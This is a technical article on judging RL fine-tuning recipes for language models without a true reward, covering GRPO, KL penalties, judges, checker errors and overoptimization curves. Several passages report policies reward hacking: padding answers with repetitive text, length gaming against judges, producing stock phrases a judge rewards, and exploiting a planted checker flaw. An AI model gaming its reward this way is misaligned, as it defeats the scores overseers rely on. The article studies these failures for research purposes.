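# Judging RL fine-tuning recipes when there is no true reward to check against

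## What a recipe comparison measures, and what is missing without an answer key

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. By this point the model has already learned to predict text from a large corpus, and usually to imitate a collection of good answers. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that after those earlier stages, models can still produce harmful answers and struggle with mathematics and code.

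An RL fine-tuning recipe is a team's choice of algorithm, loss, reward, prompts, any penalties, hyperparameters and stopping point. Theory gives little help in choosing a recipe, so teams run ablations. They change or remove one part of the recipe, hold the rest fixed, train both versions and compare the results. The comparison needs a score for each trained model. For mathematics problems, the score can come from checking answers against a key. There is no key for a cover letter or advice about a lease, so the score has to come from a person's or a model's judgement of quality.

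### One step of training

Researchers call the model under training the policy. A common way to update it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose the policy tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the words of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less so, within a limit on how far one update can go. Then the altered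 policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats. When the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its reasoning model this way, each step used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece.

Only differences in reward within a group matter. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) points out for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If a scoring model rates four answers 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3, their advantages run from −1.34 to +1.34, comparable to the gap between right and wrong answers in the example above. A pass/fail check often gives every answer in a group the same reward, which leaves the policy unchanged. A model that scores in decimals rarely does, so nearly every prompt changes the policy, whether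 or not the differences in score are meaningful.

Many recipes also restrain how far the policy drifts. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, most often the model that training started from:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence from the reference is the average difference in log-probability between the trained policy and the reference, taken over answers sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically. *DeepSeekMath* penalizes this divergence with a weight of 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* with a weight of 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty measured distance from the starting model only for the first 400 steps.

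### Where the reward comes from

A verifiable reward comes from a check that a program can run. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI had the model put its final answer in a box and compared that answer with the known result. For programming problems, DeepSeek-AI compiled the model's code and ran it against test cases.

A learned reward is a model's estimate of quality. The estimate can come from a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the standard way to build one in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model $R$ then learns scores that make those choices probable. The probability that answer A is chosen over answer B is $\sigma(R(A) - R(B))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The estimate can also come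 from an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. Some judges use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and mark each criterion as met or unmet.

The preference judgments used to train a reward model don't have to come from people. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-AI collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised. It kept only pairs with a clear margin and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. The resulting reward estimates DeepSeek-V3's judgments, which are themselves estimates of what users want.

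The same team refused to use such rewards for mathematics and code because it had seen policies engage in reward hacking, which means raising the training reward by exploiting errors or omissions in it instead of doing the task better. In one of the team's runs, the helpfulness reward kept climbing while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The final recipe used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second RL stage. The team could see the problem because it had an exact measure of programming performance, but that measure would not have revealed a decline in the quality of short stories.

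Verifiable rewards can also be incomplete, because a program can check that an answer obeys the formal constraints in a request without checking whether the answer is any good. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an attempt to fill that gap with a bonus for answers to which a reference model assigns high probability given the request. The policy learned to earn the bonus with long, repetitive text. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the measured quality of the responses fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

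### The score that ranks the recipes

After training, the team scores each recipe's policy on held-out prompts and uses that score to decide which recipe to keep. This score is easily confused with the training reward because the same scorer can produce both. The training reward is a poor basis for ranking recipes. An ablation that adds a penalty changes the reward, so the totals with and without the penalty are not on the same scale. The policy has also been optimized throughout the run to raise that reward.

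The confusion is mostly harmless when problems have exact answers. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, then tested them on nine other sets of problems. The tests used the same kind of check, plus a small model to catch right answers that the rules had wrongly rejected. Using new problems guards against memorised answers, and the check itself needs few safeguards because a correct final answer is very nearly what the team wants.

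Without an answer key, what a team can measure differs from what it wants to improve. The gold reward is the quality the team wants to raise, or a score trusted enough to stand for it, and a proxy score is any measurable score used in its place. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) popularized these terms in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where they made the difference measurable by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and tracked both scores as they optimized a policy against a smaller model, continuing past the point where the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, but a gold score is available only in experiments like these.

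Teams often have a reference judge, which is a judge or panel of judges that evaluates the trained policy but never supplies its training reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against judges of up to 14 billion parameters and had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, score the results on 1,000 held-out prompts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares twelve training judges and averages the verdicts of three separate "golden" judges. The reference judge is seldom completely separate from the training judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b had also produced the labels used to train the smaller judges.

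Judge-based comparisons often report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's, with ties usually counted as half. This rate depends on the opponent and the judge as well as the model. The last training stage of *DeepSeek-R1* raised its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 75.6 to 92.3, while its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. That stage was meant to improve general helpfulness, so a larger gain on Arena-Hard fits its purpose. But the helpfulness reward model was trained on verdicts that DeepSeek-V3 gave in response to Arena-Hard's own judging prompt. GPT-4 Turbo is a different model, but it answered much the same question, so some of the 17-point gain may come from fitting that style of judging.

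### One ablation in two settings

In this invented example, a team wants to know whether to penalise long answers. It trains one policy without the penalty and one with it, first on mathematics with a verifiable reward and then on everyday advice with a learned reward. It tests each policy on 2,000 new prompts.

| Recipe | Maths: problems solved | Maths: mean length | Advice: win rate over starting model | Advice: mean length |
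| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without length penalty | 62% | 6,000 tokens | 68% | 700 tokens |
| With length penalty | 58% | 3,500 tokens | 59% | 400 tokens |

The mathematics columns are easy to interpret. The unpenalised policy solved 80 more problems, and extra words cannot make a wrong final number count as right. A second training run with a different random seed might score a point or two higher or lower, but the team can reduce that uncertainty with as many more runs and problems as its budget allows. It can then decide whether four points of accuracy are worth 2,500 tokens per answer.

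He et al. ran a real experiment of this kind. With a length penalty, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at about 50%, compared with 55% without it. They attributed the loss to the penalty suppressing the policy's exploration of different solutions. The test has 30 problems, so five points is one and a half problems, though they averaged over 32 attempts at each. Even without the penalty, the policy shortened its answers from around 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000.

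Even when answers can be checked, benchmark scores can miss qualities such as readability. DeepSeek-AI tested a reward for keeping the model's reasoning in one language. Mathematics scores barely moved and coding scores slipped a little. On those scores alone, the team should have dropped the reward, but they kept it because it made the output readable.

The advice columns look just like the mathematics columns, and the unpenalised recipe leads by more. What the team has learned is that the judge preferred its answers more often. Perhaps the longer answers covered things that users needed. Perhaps the judge favours length. The same 68% and 59% would appear in either case, and 20,000 more prompts would only pin down the judge's preference more exactly. If $Q$ is the gold reward of each recipe's answers and $e$ is the scorer's average error on them, the gap in scores $S$ between recipes A and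 B is

$$S_A - S_B = (Q_A - Q_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

A judge that is equally lenient to every response doesn't affect the comparison between recipes, because the errors cancel. An imperfect judge can still rank recipes correctly as long as the ablation doesn't change the features the judge scores wrongly. A length penalty is harder to evaluate because it changes response length, which is one of the features judges are known to score wrongly.

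Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How2Everything*, which deals with step-by-step instructions for practical tasks. Their training judge checks for any failure that would prevent a reader from reaching the goal, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 examples. The reward also included a length control that kept answers close to the length of a reference answer. Without it, answers grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times the reference length, and the judge's scores rose from 43.52 to 54.41 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.62 to 67.00 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model had scored 38.52 before this training, so nearly two-thirds of its apparent gain without the length control depended on letting the answers grow.

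Chang and colleagues call this length gaming, with some justification, since the prompt asked for one concise sentence per step. But their own list of common failures includes steps that lack a time, quantity or temperature, and a longer step has room for those, so some of the extra score may reflect real improvement. When they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro re-score the length-controlled policies, the gains over the starting models held up. This is good evidence that the controlled recipe works, but it doesn't show how much quality the length control sacrificed.

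Other teams have seen the same growth and interpreted it differently. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that without a penalty, answers lengthened rapidly while the reasoning before them did not, and attributes this to reward hacking. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports that answers on legal and financial tasks grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900 under every training judge, but leaves open whether this was useful elaboration or exploitation. Leaving the question open seems right insofar as scores and lengths are the only evidence.

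Finer measurements help somewhat. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that RL with a rubric reward raised a benchmark score from 22.8 to 24.6 and made answers much longer, but a breakdown by criterion showed about 2% more failures on items that required the model to avoid making things up. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) uses a statistical correction to remove the influence of length and formatting from win rates. After the correction, policies trained on open-ended prompts lost 2.4 to 2.9 points, but the order of the recipes stayed the same. So the errors do not necessarily change a ranking, at least when the evaluation corrects for the relevant feature.

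An answer key makes recipes much easier to compare, even when training uses a learned reward, because you can check whether a change improved accuracy. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes policies trained on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the reward. The reward rose quickly, but accuracy on validation problems did not rise with it, and answers became much shorter. A length penalty that applied only to very short answers raised the best accuracy by 4.7%.

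### Four views of what should decide

For writing, advice and conversation, researchers disagree about what should replace the answer key. Some would choose the recipe using problems with exact answers, the setting of the large ScaleRL study, and then use it for everything else. Others would replace the gold reward with a stronger model, arguing that a capable judge kept out of training will not share most of the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Those who distrust model judges would ask people, since the scores were supposed to estimate people's preferences. Others doubt that any single score is enough and would measure many behaviours, including flattery and overconfidence, in the answers the trained model writes.

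## The case for settling recipes on problems with known answers

A program can check a model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the key in a fraction of a second. It gives the same result every time, regardless of how confident the model sounds or how much explanation it adds. Much of a recipe consists of methods for turning rewards into updates, and supporters of settling recipes on such problems argue that these methods work in much the same way whatever the reward measures. They therefore recommend that a team choose its algorithm, loss and numerical settings where it can measure the results properly, then use the best recipe for writing and advice with a different reward.

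### ScaleRL and its curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices in this way and combined the best into a recipe named ScaleRL. In most experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of the problems and, every 100 steps, had the policy attempt each one 16 times to measure the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the right answer.

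The pass rate at any one moment is a poor guide to a recipe, because some recipes improve quickly and level off while others start slowly and end higher. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each run:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent, $R_C$ is the pass rate after that compute and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. The ceiling $A$ is the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

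Suppose two recipes both start at a pass rate of 0.25 and have $B = 2$. The quick one has a ceiling of 0.55 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 0.65 and a midpoint of 3,000. After 2,000 GPU-hours their pass rates are 0.49 and 0.37, so a team that stopped there would keep the quick recipe. After 16,000 GPU-hours they are 0.55 and 0.64. Teams fit the curve to spot the better long-run recipe before doing the long run.

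The method predicted the largest run well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and when Khatri and colleagues continued training to 100,000 hours, the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for predicting pretraining results, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, which would mean that the policy eventually solved every problem.

They also ran the same recipe three times to measure repeatability, and treated differences in ceiling below 0.02 as noise because the three results varied by at most 0.015 either way. With 16,000 graded attempts per evaluation, sampling error is less than half a percentage point, so most of that noise must come from training. Grading on this scale is only practical with a program. The longest run lasted about 7,400 steps, which works out to nearly 1.2 million graded answers for a single curve.

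### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part at a time of a standard GRPO-like baseline. Changing the loss raised the ceiling substantially. The baseline uses the loss from DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. Under that loss, the policy stops learning from a token once the token's probability has moved too far in the direction of the update. CISPO, the loss that ScaleRL uses, caps the token's weight but lets the policy keep learning from it.

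Numerical precision also mattered. The software that generates the answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the loss depends on their ratio. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. These ceilings are extrapolations from fairly short runs, since the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

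Most of the other choices mainly affected how quickly the policy approached its ceiling. They included how to average the loss over tokens, how to normalise advantages, and whether to drop problems the policy had already mastered. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model did raise the ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues then started from the finished recipe, returned one choice at a time to its baseline setting, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings now fell within the 0.02 margin, even without the new loss or the extra precision. The versions differed mainly in efficiency. The fitted $B$ was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with the DAPO loss.

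32-bit arithmetic added nine points in the baseline and almost nothing in ScaleRL. Khatri and colleagues explain that it stabilizes GRPO- and DAPO-type losses, which are more affected by the mismatch. They kept it anyway, and it helped again when they trained a larger model with a different architecture. Keeping it was sensible, but its uneven effect complicates the plan to choose parts on mathematics and use them elsewhere, because an ablation measures what a part contributes to one recipe, and replacing a checker with a reward model changes the recipe.

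Even within mathematics, accuracy on held-out problems can mislead. In runs with small batches, it kept rising on the 1,000 held-out problems after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving. Khatri and colleagues chose the held-out problems because they give smooth, predictable curves, and they generally saw the two kinds of score move together. Smoothness is a reason to trust the measurement, but it doesn't show that the measurement covers everything a team wants. Neither held-out nor benchmark accuracy captures changes in behaviour such as overconfidence.

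### Rankings that change within mathematics

Teams that check against exact answers have reached different verdicts on the overlong penalty, a deduction for answers that come close to the length limit. Their verdicts should be similar if exact answers settle which recipe is best. DAPO includes the penalty. Khatri and colleagues tested a version that starts at 12,000 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 14,000. They compared it with cutting the model off and telling it to answer, and the difference in ceiling was within their margin. In JustRL, He and colleagues found that a similar penalty lowered the AIME 2024 score by five points.

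He and colleagues infer that the penalty suppressed exploration from a drop in entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 in the original recipe but fell to 0.5–0.6 with the penalty. Five points could be chance on so small a test, but the fall in entropy makes it more likely that the penalty changed how the policy learned. The experiments also differ in model size (1.5 billion parameters against 8 billion) and in what the penalty replaced, and either difference could explain the conflict. They conclude only that the penalty works in DAPO's setting and not in theirs.

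*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) looked for such reversals systematically. An earlier comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs by Li's count, but at a single model size. Li did about 240 runs with models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The project took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $705, so exact-answer comparisons can be cheap.

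The methods included supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates good solutions, and a form of GRPO. The others learn from pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. KTO and SimPO are variants of DPO. Li trained the models on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, and also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on the harder MATH benchmark.

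| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% | not run |
| SFT | 54.4% | 27.0% | 76.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% | 85.8% |

Li tested five methods at both sizes: SFT, KTO, DPO, SimPO and IPO, another DPO variant. SimPO went from last place at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, and SFT went from first to last. Li calls this a complete reversal, which slightly overstates it, since IPO beat KTO at both sizes.

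SimPO rose from last on the training task to second on MATH, but only 0.54 points separate the five methods on MATH. With 5,000 test problems, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so the order could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that a 19-point gap on the training task almost disappeared on a related one.

The way answers were matched explains much of the result at 7 billion parameters. The scores in the table use strict matching, which requires the answer in a set format. Flexible matching, which picks the answer out of whatever the model wrote, lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and raised SFT's by 3.9 points to about 80.3%. SimPO's lead shrank from more than nine points to less than one. SimPO had mostly taught the model to put its answers in the required format. That might be useful, but a team that took the strict scores as a measure of reasoning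 would overestimate SimPO's advantage.

Li's study has other weaknesses. It has one author and tests one family of models, Qwen 2.5. Each method had only one or two random seeds at 3 billion parameters. A software bug made many runs with supposedly different seeds identical. Li fixed the bug and repeated the smaller experiments, but the 7-billion-parameter runs have no real estimate of chance variation. Those runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Li found that LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but did not have the hardware to check at 7 billion. The larger experiments also left out GRPO, so the reversal concerns imitation and offline preference methods, not the online RL recipes that Khatri and colleagues compared. The study is a good reason to repeat a comparison at the size one intends to use, but it doesn't show that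 ScaleRL's conclusions would reverse.

### Errors in the checker

Li's strict and flexible scores differ because answers are hard to check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checking errors. Rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of right ones. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, usually with an unexpected format, notation or language. Error rates also depend heavily on configuration. Four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Programming tests tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty code.

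Some of these errors do little harm in training. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is the signal that the policy learns from:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

On one set of problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. For a language model checking the same kind of answers, the corresponding error rates were 33.6% and 16.2%, so $J$ was 0.50. As long as $J$ is positive, random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% when none were.

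Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much worse. When researchers planted a flaw in the checker that rewarded any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on simple arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound one. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate.

A more accurate checker doesn't always produce a better policy. When He and colleagues gave the recipe with the length penalty a checker that rejected fewer correct answers, accuracy fell again, from 50% to 45%. They suggest that the original, stricter checker had pushed the policy to be precise, but they did not test this explanation. Other teams in Gupta and Joshi's review gained two or three points by accepting correct answers that had been wrongly rejected, so the value of a more accurate checker also depends on the rest of the recipe.

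The choice of model can also distort a comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The gains did not carry over to models from other families. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete more than half of them when given the first 60% of each. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A recipe that does best on such a model and benchmark may only be good at bringing out what the model already knew.

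The main advantage of exact answers is still that people can use them to settle disagreements between checkers. If one checker accepts 0.5 as a match for 1/2 and another rejects it, a team can look at the answer to see which is wrong, fix that checker, rescore the saved answers and check whether the ranking of recipes holds. There is often no comparable reference for deciding between two versions of a condolence letter.

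### Which checkpoint to score

A training run produces a series of saved models, or checkpoints, and a team has to choose one to represent the recipe. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses each method's best checkpoint on validation tasks. A method that deteriorates late in training can therefore keep its peak score. This is fair if the team would stop training at that checkpoint in practice, but it hides instability that would matter in a longer run.

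*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tests how much the rule for choosing checkpoints matters. It compares four methods for choosing where to branch a partial solution, using three models on mathematics and code, and scores the same 24 runs under several rules. Using the best checkpoint instead of the one at a fixed point in training added an average of 1.98 points to the older methods' scores and 1.71 to the new methods' scores. The new methods kept their overall lead in mathematics on all three models, but smaller differences were less stable. On one model, the two new methods scored 23.3 and 22.2 at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed point. A lead of a point or so can depend on the checkpoint rule even when every problem has a known answer.

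### Carrying a recipe over to learned rewards

The parts of a recipe most likely to transfer are those that act before or after scoring. For example, 32-bit arithmetic reduces a mismatch that arises when the model computes the probability of a token, and this mismatch would occur whether a checker or a reward model graded the answer. Much of the work of keeping long runs stable also doesn't depend on the grader. If a loss makes training diverge on mathematics, a team has good reason to distrust it for essays.

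Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this kind of transfer directly by running nearly the same comparison under both kinds of reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model either on mathematics with an answer checker or on ordinary user requests with a reward model. In each setting they compared GRPO with several forms of DPO. Offline DPO learns from answers the starting model wrote before training. Online DPO uses fresh answers from the current policy at every step, and semi-online DPO updates the model that writes the answers only every few steps. For the user requests, GPT-4o judged the trained models on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

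| Method | Maths: MATH-500 | Requests: AlpacaEval | Requests: Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Learning from fresh or fairly fresh answers beat offline DPO by a large margin in both settings, so a team that had run only the mathematics experiment would have been right to drop offline DPO for user requests too. The order among the better methods is less clear. On mathematics, they are within about 1.5 points of each other, roughly the standard error. On user requests, online DPO leads GRPO by 3.7 points on one benchmark and trails it by 3.9 on the other.

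The details carried over less well. Updating the answer-writing model every 100 steps gave the highest MATH-500 score, 58.9, but was too unstable with the settings used for the reward model. Answers to mathematics problems sometimes collapsed to very short lengths, while answers trained against the reward model grew longer, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher. Entropy fell sharply on mathematics and less on user requests. The two tasks also used different hyperparameters. The results are encouraging evidence that broad choices, such as online or offline training, carry over, but they come from one starting model and one reward model, and language models judged the results on user requests.

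Some of ScaleRL's parts have no obvious equivalent under a learned reward. It drops problems once the policy solves them at least 90% of the time, but a learned reward doesn't define what counts as solving a prompt. It also leaves out groups of answers that all earn the same reward, which are rare with a reward model. Khatri and colleagues found that three ways of normalising advantages performed about equally well, but their answers were graded only as right or wrong. The choice could matter much more with a reward model's continuous scores.

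Length penalties are the clearest case where a result from mathematics might mislead. The JustRL result is a reason to leave them out, because a long wrong answer gets no reward and the policy shortened its answers without a penalty. A reward model, however, may reward length directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, includes a length penalty in its reward-model stage, where the aim is concise and helpful answers. The penalty lowers the score of an overlong answer if that score is positive and leaves negative scores alone. The two decisions could both be right, since the penalty addresses a different problem.

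Exploration, which helps on mathematics, may also become a risk when the scorer is flawed. A policy that keeps trying different approaches has more chances to find correct solutions, but with a flawed scorer it also has more chances to find answers that score well for bad reasons. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy learned to produce stock opening phrases that a judge rewarded, and 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Their review suggests that a policy has to produce such a trigger by chance before it can learn to exploit it, so a recipe that explores widely may find one sooner. Leaving out the KL penalty, as ScaleRL and JustRL both do, is riskier for the same reason.

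The most serious objection concerns efficiency, which was the main difference between recipes in the longer ScaleRL experiments. The ScaleRL curve never turns down, so reaching the ceiling sooner is always better. With a learned reward, the gold score can peak and then fall, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If one recipe reaches that peak after 200 steps and another after 400, then at step 400 the faster recipe has the higher learned reward but may well have worse answers.

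Speed isn't harmful in itself, since a team that could stop each recipe at its peak might get the same quality from the faster one with half the training. But finding the peak requires a score that falls when quality falls. In mathematics, the answer key provided that score. For user requests, Lanchantin and colleagues chose their checkpoints by the reward model's score, adjusted for length. The adjustment guards against one known error in the reward model, but if the policy had found another, the score could keep rising while quality fell.

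## The case for letting a stronger model stand in for the true reward

Some researchers would use a stronger model that plays no part in training to score the answers and find the point where quality starts to fall. A policy learns to exploit its reward model's mistakes, many of which come from that model's small size or limited data. A larger model with different training should make different mistakes, so it will often give only an ordinary score to an answer that the reward model overrates. It can also score thousands of answers at every checkpoint, which few teams could pay people to do.

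The most careful evidence for this approach comes from experiments in which the stronger model's judgments are correct by definition. The claim that a strong model can also stand in for real users is separate, and its main support is that model judges and people tend to rank models in similar orders.

### A gold reward by definition

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. The gold model cannot be wrong here, because the experiment defines quality as that model's score.

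Gao and colleagues optimized policies against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy's weights stay the same, but it writes n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was RL with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Picking the best of 1,000 answers, for example, gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 and a $d$ of about 2.4. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the gold score $R$ followed these curves:

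$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends back down. Gao and colleagues fitted both separately for each method. Under RL, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger reward model therefore lets the policy be optimized further before the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

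Random error in the proxy would not produce the downturn. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance (both normally distributed), the gold score would rise by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to go wrong systematically on answers unlike those in its training data. For instance, a proxy trained on short answers might learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to account for most of $\beta$.

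### Two recipes that cross

Under these curves, the result of an ablation can depend on when training stops. Suppose recipe A has $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and recipe B has $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$ (the coefficients are invented, and the logarithms are natural). Suppose also that the proxy score rises by 1.1 per unit of $d$ under A and by 1.3 under B. Gao and colleagues saw the proxy score rise in a roughly straight line at larger distances.

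| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score, A | Gold score, B | Proxy score, A | Proxy score, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.57 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

B has the better answers at $d = 2$, the recipes are level at $d = e$ (about 2.72), and A is well ahead at $d = 5$. The proxy scores don't reveal this crossing, because they rise throughout and always favour B. A run doesn't have to be unusually long to reach it. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If $d$ reaches 2 after 400 steps, it reaches 5 after about 1,000. Two teams could therefore stop at 400 and 1,000 steps, choose B and A respectively, and both be right about the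 models they had trained.

A team with a gold score could compare the recipes at their peaks instead. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so A reaches its best score of 1.79 at $d = 4.48$ and B reaches its best score of 1.63 at $d = 2.72$. A is the better recipe if the team can stop each run at its peak. Comparing recipes at the same $d$ is less reliable, especially when they use different algorithms. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to improve the answers, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods.

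Gao and colleagues' ablation of the KL penalty shows what a gold score can add. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without it, but their gold scores were not measurably better. The penalty mostly made training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would have done. A team that compared only proxy scores at equal KL would have credited the penalty with an improvement that did not appear in the gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on hyperparameters.

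### How far the preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If $\Delta$ is the average gain in gold reward over the starting model, the paper proves that

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

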